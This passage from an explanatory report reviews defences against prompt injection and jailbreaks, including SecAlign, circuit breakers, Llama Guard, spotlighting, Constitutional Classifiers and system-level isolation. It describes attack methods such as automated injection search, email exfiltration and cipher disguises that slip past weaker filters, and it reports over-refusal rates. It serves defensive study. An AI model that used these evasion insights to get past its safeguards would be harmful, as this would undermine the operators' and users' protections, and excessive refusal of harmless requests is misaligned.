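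Automated attacks succeeded much more often. In one kind, an LLM repeatedly rewrites the injection to suit the task. Training cut the success rate of these attacks from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Another kind, which uses the model's own internal calculations to search for effective text, still succeeded in more than half the cases on both models. The training examples were all simple injections that were not tailored to the task, and the resistance the models learned from them did not fully extend to injections that were.

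### Preferring one answer to another

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, October 2024) offered an explanation for that failure. StruQ's loss raises the probability of the correct answer but has no term for the wrong one. Because an LLM can produce an astronomical number of different answers, making the correct one more likely may barely lower the probability of the particular answer the attacker wants. The missing term would hardly matter in an image classifier with ten categories, where making one category more likely makes the others less likely.

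SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. The researchers again planted one example's instruction in another example's data. The preferred answer, $y_w$, responds to the real instruction, and the rejected answer, $y_l$, responds to the planted one. Both already exist in the public dataset, because the planted instruction came with an answer of its own, so nobody has to write or judge anything. The obvious loss would be $\log p(y_l \mid x) - \log p(y_w \mid x)$, but earlier work had found that it tends to make models incoherent. SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers already used to teach models which answers people like:

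$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad g(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, and $p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The quantity $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely training has made that answer. The constant $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, scales the difference between the two answers' values of $g$. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns this into a penalty that approaches zero as the number approaches 1. Because the loss compares the model's probabilities with the frozen copy's, it also keeps the model from drifting too far from that copy.

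In the email assistant, $x$ is the instruction to summarise the morning's mail together with the emails, one of which contains a request for the sales figures. The preferred answer is the summary, and the rejected answer is a message that sends the figures. To use invented numbers, the frozen copy might give the summary a log probability of −40 and the message −30. These values are very negative because each is a sum over all the tokens in the answer. The undefended model is therefore more likely to send the figures than to write this summary.

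At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then moves the summary's log-probability to −38 and the message's to −70, so that $g$ is +2 for the summary and −40 for the message. The difference is 42, which $\beta$ scales to 4.2. Since $\sigma(4.2)$ is about 0.985, the loss is now about 0.015. The example's effect on further training is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.015, so it hardly changes the model any more. StruQ's loss on the same example would have gone from 40 to 38, because it depends only on the summary.

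Something like this took place in the researchers' measurements on Llama-7B. StruQ brought the average log probability of the rejected answers down to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300, without hurting the preferred ones. The attack results followed the same order:

| Model | Measure | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best hand-written attack | 51% | 0% | 0% |
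| | Best automated attack | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| | Answer quality (win rate) | 85.4% | 80.8% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Best hand-written attack | 59% | 2% | 0% |
| | Best automated attack | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| | Answer quality (win rate) | 67.0% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama-7B | Best hand-written attack | 75% | 0.5% | 0% |
| | Best automated attack | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| | Answer quality (win rate) | 55.5% | 54.6% | 56.1% |

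*SecAlign* reports attack success rates below 10% in its abstract, but the rate for Llama-7B was 14%. The automated attacks had full access to the defended models, which is more than most real attackers would have, but the attacker's goal was again mostly to make the model print one word.

Results were more mixed on a larger benchmark, with a different injected task in each of 9,100 examples. SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 64% to 6.5% for injections at the end of the data, the position used in its training, but only from 54.7% to 11% for those at the beginning. StruQ kept the rate at about 2% or lower, but GPT-4 preferred its answers to the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign, where 50% would mean equal quality. The model also lost two to three points on a broad test of knowledge.

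A model trained to ignore commands in its data might fail when someone wants it to work on them, for example to translate a list of orders. Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite sentences that happened to be commands. In a hand-checked sample of 50, the SecAlign model rewrote 52% as asked, compared with 16% for the undefended model.

### From answering questions to using tools

The SecAlign paper acknowledged that its model had not been tested with more than one legitimate instruction. Agents routinely face several, since the system prompt contains instructions for using their tools and the user then adds a task. In July 2025, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a joint Meta and Berkeley project with the same first author, reported that multiple instructions were a serious problem.

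The researchers also tried the method on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, using office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. The trained model often returned nothing. Every injected instruction in training had come at the end of the input, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's request. This model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking it. When the researchers instead put about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the input data during training, it completed 84.5%.

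Meta-SecAlign also replaced the answers in the training set with ones that the model itself wrote before the training. The original answers came from an older model, and training on them made the new model's style more dated as well as making it more secure. The model writes the preferred answer when given the clean input and the rejected answer when given only the planted instruction, so it doesn't need to be able to resist injections already. On the benchmark of 9,100 examples, injections succeeded 4.0% of the time after training on the model's own answers, compared with 36.2% after training on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model.

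With both changes, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, complete attacks fell from 2.4% to none, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 62.2% to 59.5%. The original SecAlign method had cut that share to 45.9%. Unexpectedly, the defended model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Resistance to injection cannot explain a gain on tasks without injections, so the fine-tuning must also have improved how the model handles tools.

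Meta released defended models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for commercial use. Chen and colleagues also applied the training method to newer Llama and Qwen models. They call the work an initial step rather than a solution. The defence still relies on the application to put untrusted text in the right channel.

### Circuit breakers

A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so ranking sources or putting data in a separate channel doesn't help much. Developers instead train models to refuse dangerous requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training leaves the model able to produce the harmful answer. Their method, from Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, interferes with the internal process that produces the answer, so the attacker's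 choice of wording should matter less.

Each layer of an LLM turns every token into a long list of numbers called a representation. The list defines an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the arrow's direction reflects what the model is processing at that point. Circuit breakers change the directions associated with harmful output.

The training uses two sets of text. For the harmful set, a model without safety training wrote dangerous requests and answers, and the researchers removed any that were too similar to the test questions. Some models already refuse such requests, and the harmful representations don't appear while a model is refusing, so for these models the researchers kept only the harmful answers. The other set, called the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, it also contains examples of correct refusals,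 to preserve the refusals the model had already learned.

The loss compares the representations in the model being trained, $h_{\text{new}}$, with those in a frozen copy, $h_{\text{old}}$, on a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term is therefore large while the model represents the harmful text as it used to, and falls to 0 once the new representation is at right angles to the old one. Because the term is the maximum of the cosine and 0, turning the arrow further does not reduce the loss. The second term is the distance between the old and new representations of the harmless text, so it penalises any change to them.

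At step $t$ of $T$, the weight on harmful text, $c_s$, is $\alpha(1 - t/2T)$, and the weight on harmless text, $c_r$, is $\alpha t/2T$. For Llama-3, $\alpha$ was set to 10, so $c_s$ falls from 10 to 5 while $c_r$ rises from almost 0 to 5. Training therefore focuses first on breaking the harmful representations and then increasingly on preserving the others. The loss was applied at two layers, and training took 150 steps, or about twenty minutes on one processor.

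When a jailbreak gets past the refusal of a model trained with circuit breakers, the model may begin the harmful answer and then produce meaningless text. Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one specific attack averaged 31.7%. It resisted that attack slightly better than the circuit-breaker model did but was much weaker against most of the others. The worst single result for circuit breakers was 23.3%, on Mistral.

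The models' scores on general tests barely changed. To measure over-refusal, the researchers used 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and nearly tripled for Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Both rates were still well below the 20.6% they measured for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

Zou and colleagues also tested the method on agents, using 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending a fraudulent email. It cut Llama-3's compliance from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the test forced the model to begin a tool call. These requests came from the user and were dangerous in themselves. The method works on output that a model should never produce, which does not include forwarding the sales figures.

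Its protection also depends on what the training set covers. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted that category well and others less reliably. Training on narrow categories, such as cybercrime, carried over to other categories less well than training on broad ones. All of these tests used single requests, so they don't show whether the models resist jailbreaks that build up over several turns.

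### The contest and its twenty thousand attempts

Contestants competing for a five-figure sum in prize money needed about 20,000 tries to break a model protected by circuit breakers, according to the review of the year by the Center for AI Safety (2024), which had helped develop the method.

Although at least one contestant succeeded, the figure is good evidence that the model was hard to break by the usual methods. The contestants could win money and were free to invent new attacks, which a fixed benchmark does not allow.

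The count of 20,000 attempts before the first success is much weaker as a measurement. The Center doesn't say in its account how many people took part, what counted as an attempt or how ordinary models fared under the same rules. Twenty thousand careless attempts by a crowd would be weaker evidence of resistance than two thousand by experts. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to work, but even if they were, a first success on attempt 20,000 would fit any success rate between about one in 5,400 and one in 790,000, with 95% confidence.

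The count also applies only to the first successful attack. If the wording that worked can be reused, the next person needs only one attempt. A program sending one attempt per second could also make twenty thousand in under six hours, if the service allowed it.

### Why training gives no guarantee

All of these methods make bad outputs less likely on average over a set of examples, while an attacker needs only one input on which the model fails. In principle, training could take account of this. For each example, it would look for the attack that does the most damage to the current model and then train on that attack, which in symbols is

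$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, x)\Bigr],$$

where the maximum runs over the attacks on each example. Researchers have long trained image classifiers this way. Chen and colleagues explain why SecAlign does not. The strongest search for injections takes more than half an hour per example, so running it inside the training would cost thousands of processor-hours even for a small dataset. They trained on cheap, simple injections and relied on the lesson to carry over. It mostly did, but nothing in the mathematics required it to. Even the full version would cover only the attacks that the search could find. The protection of a parameterised database query, by contrast, holds for every possible entry.

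Outside tests have found weaknesses in models trained to resist attacks. Within weeks of the circuit-breaker paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that the original tests had probably overestimated the method's robustness to attacks on the numerical form of the input, which users of a hosted model cannot normally reach. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reported using attacks designed around the models' architecture to break fine-tuned injection defences, the family that includes StruQ and SecAlign.

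Defenders reply that making attacks harder is still worthwhile. An attacker could write an injection for an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct in seconds and succeed half the time. None of the hand-written attacks in the main tests worked against the SecAlign version, so the attacker had to turn to hours of computation with full access to the model. Many would give up or choose an easier target. A jailbreaker who needs thousands of attempts also gives the provider more chances to notice and close the account.

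This argument is strongest for hosted models, where each attempt leaves a trace. It is weaker for models like Meta's, because anyone can download a copy and practise attacks on it unobserved before trying them on a real product. It is also weaker if one successful injection works against many users, since the attacker has to find it only once.

Wallace and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a complement to measures such as asking the user to approve an action, and the SecAlign researchers do not regard their method as a standalone solution. Reducing the attack success rate from 97% to 8% is a large improvement for an assistant that can only write summaries. But if the improvement leads its developer to let it send mail without asking, users may end up less safe than before.

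## How did filters and marked-up inputs work, and what did they miss?

Only someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can retrain it. A company that builds an email assistant on a hosted model usually doesn't have them, so it has to work on the text that enters and leaves the model. It can use a filter to block text that looks harmful, or let everything through but mark the untrusted parts so that the model can tell them apart from the rest. Model makers use filters too, because they can update a filter without retraining the model.

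### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads another model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in July 2024, is itself an LLM with eight billion parameters. It reads a prompt or an answer and writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the kinds of harm involved if the text is unsafe. The model's documentation, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, defamation, hate and the abuse of tools that run code. The probability of the first token serves as a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the application blocks the text. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

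According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers started with the labelled English prompts and answers used for the first Llama Guard, then added examples in other languages and examples of tool use. To get enough unsafe answers, they had an LLM respond to dangerous prompts. Llama 3 labelled the new answers, and both people and Llama 3 helped clean the data. Prompts were much harder to label than answers, for both people and models.

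An application can run the filter on the input, on the output or on both. Meta measured how each choice changed the behaviour of its largest Llama 3 model in English:

| Where Llama Guard 3 sits | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | −76% | +95% |
| Output only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These changes are relative to the model without a filter, so if it had wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 4% with both filters. Filtering only the output gave most of the benefit with only a quarter of the extra refusals. This is probably because a question can sound dangerous when its answer is harmless, and an input filter runs before there is an answer to check. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) found the same pattern with requests for help with cybercrime. Filtering both inputs and outputs roughly halved the number of times Llama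 3 complied. With both filters, the system also refused 10% of borderline but legitimate requests, compared with 2% with only the output filter.

An input filter delays the first word of the answer unless the application runs it alongside the model. An output filter has to wait for the whole answer or judge an unfinished one. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, measured about 0.17 seconds per prompt for Llama Guard 3 on a single data-centre processor. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists a price of $0.484 per million tokens read, or about $484 for a million requests of 1,000 tokens each. Meta also released a compressed version, over 40% smaller, which caught 92.5% of harmful English answers, compared with 93.1% for the full version. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes a later model in the family, Llama Guard 4,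 which has 12 billion parameters and also reads images.

### When attacks are rare

A filter can catch most attacks, rarely block harmless requests, and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%. It stops 95 attacks and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Under 2% of its roughly 5,095 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 10,500.

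Test results often hide this problem, because tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than an application would normally receive. In Meta's English test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful answers with a false positive rate of 4.0%, and 94.7% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 43% of the test examples were harmful. At the same rates, an application with 100 harmful answers in a million would get about 40,000 false alarms and 93 real ones, so only about one alarm in 430 would be real. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than a test set, so there might be fewer false alarms in practice. But Llama Guard 3's false positive rate was 17.6% in tests of tool use, the setting where agents work.

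Few early defences both stopped attacks and let harmless requests through. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of jailbreak against seven defences on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The defences included OpenAI's hosted moderation service, two open-source filters and methods that randomly alter the prompt. They counted how many malicious prompts and how many harmless ones got past each defence. Only Bergeron, which uses a second LLM to check the first, did well. The other six either failed to stop the jailbreaks or blocked harmless prompts. The study predates Llama Guard 3, and developers have since replaced all three models.

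When a filter flags a request, the application can ask the user to confirm it or pass it to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing it. This makes false alarms much less annoying.

### Filters for prompt injection

None of Llama Guard's categories covers prompt injection, and adding one would be hard because an injected instruction can look just like a request from the user. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that documents also contain instructions meant for their human readers. A filter therefore cannot simply block every instruction it finds in an email.

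Meta released a second classifier in 2024, Prompt Guard, to detect both jailbreaks and injections. It has only 86 million parameters, about a hundredth of Llama Guard's, so it is cheap enough to run on everything the model reads. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these results:

| Test set | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks similar to the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
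| Injections similar to the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| English jailbreaks from elsewhere | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Machine-translated jailbreaks | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Indirect injections from elsewhere | 71.4% | 1.0% |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* concludes that Prompt Guard "generalizes well to new distributions". That is fair for jailbreaks but generous for indirect injections, since the filter missed more than a quarter of them. Meta was more cautious in its documentation, which Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page reproduces. Meta warned that because the model was public, attackers could use it to design attacks it would misclassify, and that some attacks depend too much on the application for any single model to catch. It still considered the filter usually worthwhile, because less motivated attackers fall back on well-known phrases. It advised developers to fine-tune the model on data from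 their own application for the best results.

*Prompt Guard 2* no longer has a separate label for injections. According to Mozilla's documentation, it classifies prompts as benign or malicious and focuses on explicit attacks. It is therefore less likely to flag an ordinary instruction in an email, but also less suited to catching an injection worded as a polite request for the sales figures.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a hosted filter for the same two problems. The application sends it the user's message and, separately, the documents the model is about to read, and the service returns a verdict on each. This separation marks which text may have come from strangers, information that a classifier lacks when it receives a single block of text. Attackers also can't download a hosted filter and practise on their own copy. But the application has to wait for another server and share its users'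 text with it. Developers still need to measure a hosted filter's false alarms on their own traffic, for the same reason Meta gives for fine-tuning Prompt Guard.

### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2024, changes the appearance of untrusted text instead of blocking it, and explains the change to the model in the system prompt. StruQ relies on a model trained to recognise reserved markers, but spotlighting needs no training, so a developer can use it with a model that someone else hosts.

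There are three variants:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the document, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol throughout the document, for example in place of every space, so that each part of the text carries the mark.
- **Encoding** converts the whole document into another notation, such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. The model has to decode the text as it works.

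To test them, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an injection that told the model to reply with a particular word. They had GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003, summarise the documents or answer questions about them. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injection in 50–60% of the summaries. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, and delimiting cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding to 0.0%. When answering questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo still followed 8.0% of the injections with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. The paper's headline claim of a rate below 2% therefore holds for encoding but not always for datamarking.

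Datamarking did not harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests, which covered reading comprehension, word meaning, yes-or-no questions and the tone of film reviews. Encoding hardly affected GPT-4 on most of these tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse because it made mistakes decoding the text. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too.

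The experiment used a simple attack not designed to get around the defence, so the low rates show what happens when an attacker doesn't know about the marking. Hines and colleagues explain the method as a continuous signal of where the text came from, but in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers inserted a special token into emails after every eight characters and found that the benefit came mainly from breaking up the words of the injection. This made the model less likely to read those words as a command, while its summaries stayed mostly intact. The researchers expected the defence to work poorly for attacks in some languages. If their explanation is right, spotlighting works partly by making text harder to read, and a model that reads broken text better could lose some of the protection.

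### Filters trained from written rules

In 2024, Anthropic tested a more ambitious filter, aimed at jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main goal, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. These mattered most because someone without training would need correct and detailed answers at every step of a long process. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time. The paper gives a similar calculation as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

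The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of what the filter should allow and what it should block. It allows explaining school chemistry, for example, and blocks acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate these, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another LLM invents new attacks. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate the data again without collecting examples from real users.

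They train two classifiers on this material. One judges the prompt, and the other follows the answer as the model writes it. After each token $t$, the second classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the application stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t),$$

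where $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p_t$ in the first case and $-\log(1-p_t)$ in the second, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from forgetting how language works, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. During training the researchers gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter works in use, since an application that has stopped an answer cannot take the decision back.

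In the first big test, 183 active participants spent two months trying to break a prototype for prizes of up to $15,000, working more than 3,000 hours in total by Sharma and colleagues' estimate. They had to find one jailbreak that got answers to all ten dangerous questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got all ten, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chat service, too much for use in a product.

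The researchers then built a version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and used it to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. On about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These figures are much better, but they come from automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the earlier version, which refused nearly half of all requests.

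The goal also drew criticism. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports from the test contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these got their marks through long answers or harmless-sounding rewordings, and that no report had more than five answers that met a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

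### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a demonstration model guarded by its classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post accompanying the paper, reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that the winners shared $55,000.

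Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a product it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly set them off. Both points are reasonable, but the challenge still showed that people with no access to the filter's internal workings could break it in a week.

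### What a weaker filter cannot read

Ciphers, encodings and harmless substitute words were among the most successful strategies in the challenge. They exploit the main weakness of filters, because a filter that is weaker than the model it guards may fail to interpret text that the model can. In the spotlighting experiment, GPT-4 could work with encoded documents that GPT-3.5 Turbo garbled, so a filter built on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had trouble judging them. A filter's ability to interpret text can also vary by language. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful answers in English but 80.5% in its other languages.

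Using a larger filter helps. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. In January 2026, Shahin and Alsmadi gave 100 attack prompts to five Llama Guard models. The smallest, with one billion parameters, flagged 76%, compared with 33% for Llama Guard 3 at eight billion and 7% for its predecessor, Llama Guard 2. This is poor evidence that small filters are better, because the test contained no harmless prompts, and a filter that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The test also included dangers such as misinformation and excessive use of computing power, which Llama Guard's categories don't cover. The results are still a useful warning that a guard model can miss most of what a developer hopes it will catch.

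A filter as large as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer. Disguises also have a drawback for attackers, because a model that has to answer in code usually answers less well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two such jailbreaks on a test of graduate-level science. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers, since it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model's answers less.

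### The cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced part of the problem to using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. An attacker could scatter a request across a long, innocent-looking input, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one.

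In the final design, a linear probe checks each exchange first by computing a weighted sum of internal values that the guarded model has already produced while writing the answer. The researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token for a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe is also less likely to miss a disguised request that the model can decode, because it uses the model's own representation of the text, which may already reflect the decoded meaning. When an exchange looks suspicious, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combination worked better than either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

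Training a probe to watch an answer in progress raises a difficulty. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, and an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for that shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and then weight the loss at each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

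If the scores at three points in a harmful answer are −4, −4 and 3, the last one receives 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless beginning low scores with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on any point that the probe confidently but wrongly scores as harmful.

The researchers ran the bounty test on each design. They counted a breach as serious if one attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

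| System | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% reported in the original paper. Compared with the rebuilt version of the old design in the same study, refusals fell by about a third.

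The gain in robustness is less certain, because serious breaches were rare. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious breaches. If attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

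## How can an application stay safe when its model is fooled?

Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but some still do, so system-level defences limit what the application lets the model read, do or send. Ordinary program code enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. In 2024 developers mostly relied on a few simple limits, while researchers designed applications in which the model that plans never reads text from outside.

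### Simple limits on the assistant

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An email assistant that writes summaries doesn't need permission to send mail. Without it, the assistant cannot email the sales figures to a stranger, but users have to send their own replies. An application can also set permissions for each task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tried this with GPT-4o on office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Before starting, the model listed the tools it needed, and the application withheld the rest. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20.

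This doesn't help when the attacker needs only the same tools as the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Applications can also ask the user to confirm serious actions, such as sending or deleting an email. A user who reads carefully will notice a wrong recipient or a strange message, but can still miss data hidden in characters the screen doesn't display. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation is a light burden on a desktop screen but a much heavier one when the user talks to the assistant through a watch. Mail within the company needs the check too, because an injected message could ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore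 an alert.

Most users will not stay attentive to confirmation prompts. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, expected them to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, because people use an assistant to avoid tedious work and confirming its actions is tedious. Even experts have lapses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

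Blocking links and images closes the route that attackers used in the Copilot and ChatGPT cases. Willison advised developers to allow only approved addresses, and to approve only sites that would not pass data on to an attacker. Users lose some useful links, and an injected model could still persuade them to paste a block of scrambled text into the attacker's website.

If the assistant writes and runs programs, the developer can run them in a sandbox, a separate environment with only the connections the task needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions about a company's databases by writing code. A sandbox prevents injected code from changing the company's live systems or contacting an outside server, and they judge that it makes the agent no less useful. The code could still reveal confidential data in the charts and answers the agent is supposed to produce.

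### Separating planning from reading

These limits apply to an action regardless of whose text prompted it. In April 2023 Willison proposed a design that separates the user's text from outside text by using two LLMs. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of this model at any time.

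An ordinary program, the controller, sits between the two models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model, has the controller store the answer as VAR2, and has it display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the names, so it cannot follow an instruction in the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

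Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It was complicated to build and worse to use. A single programming mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

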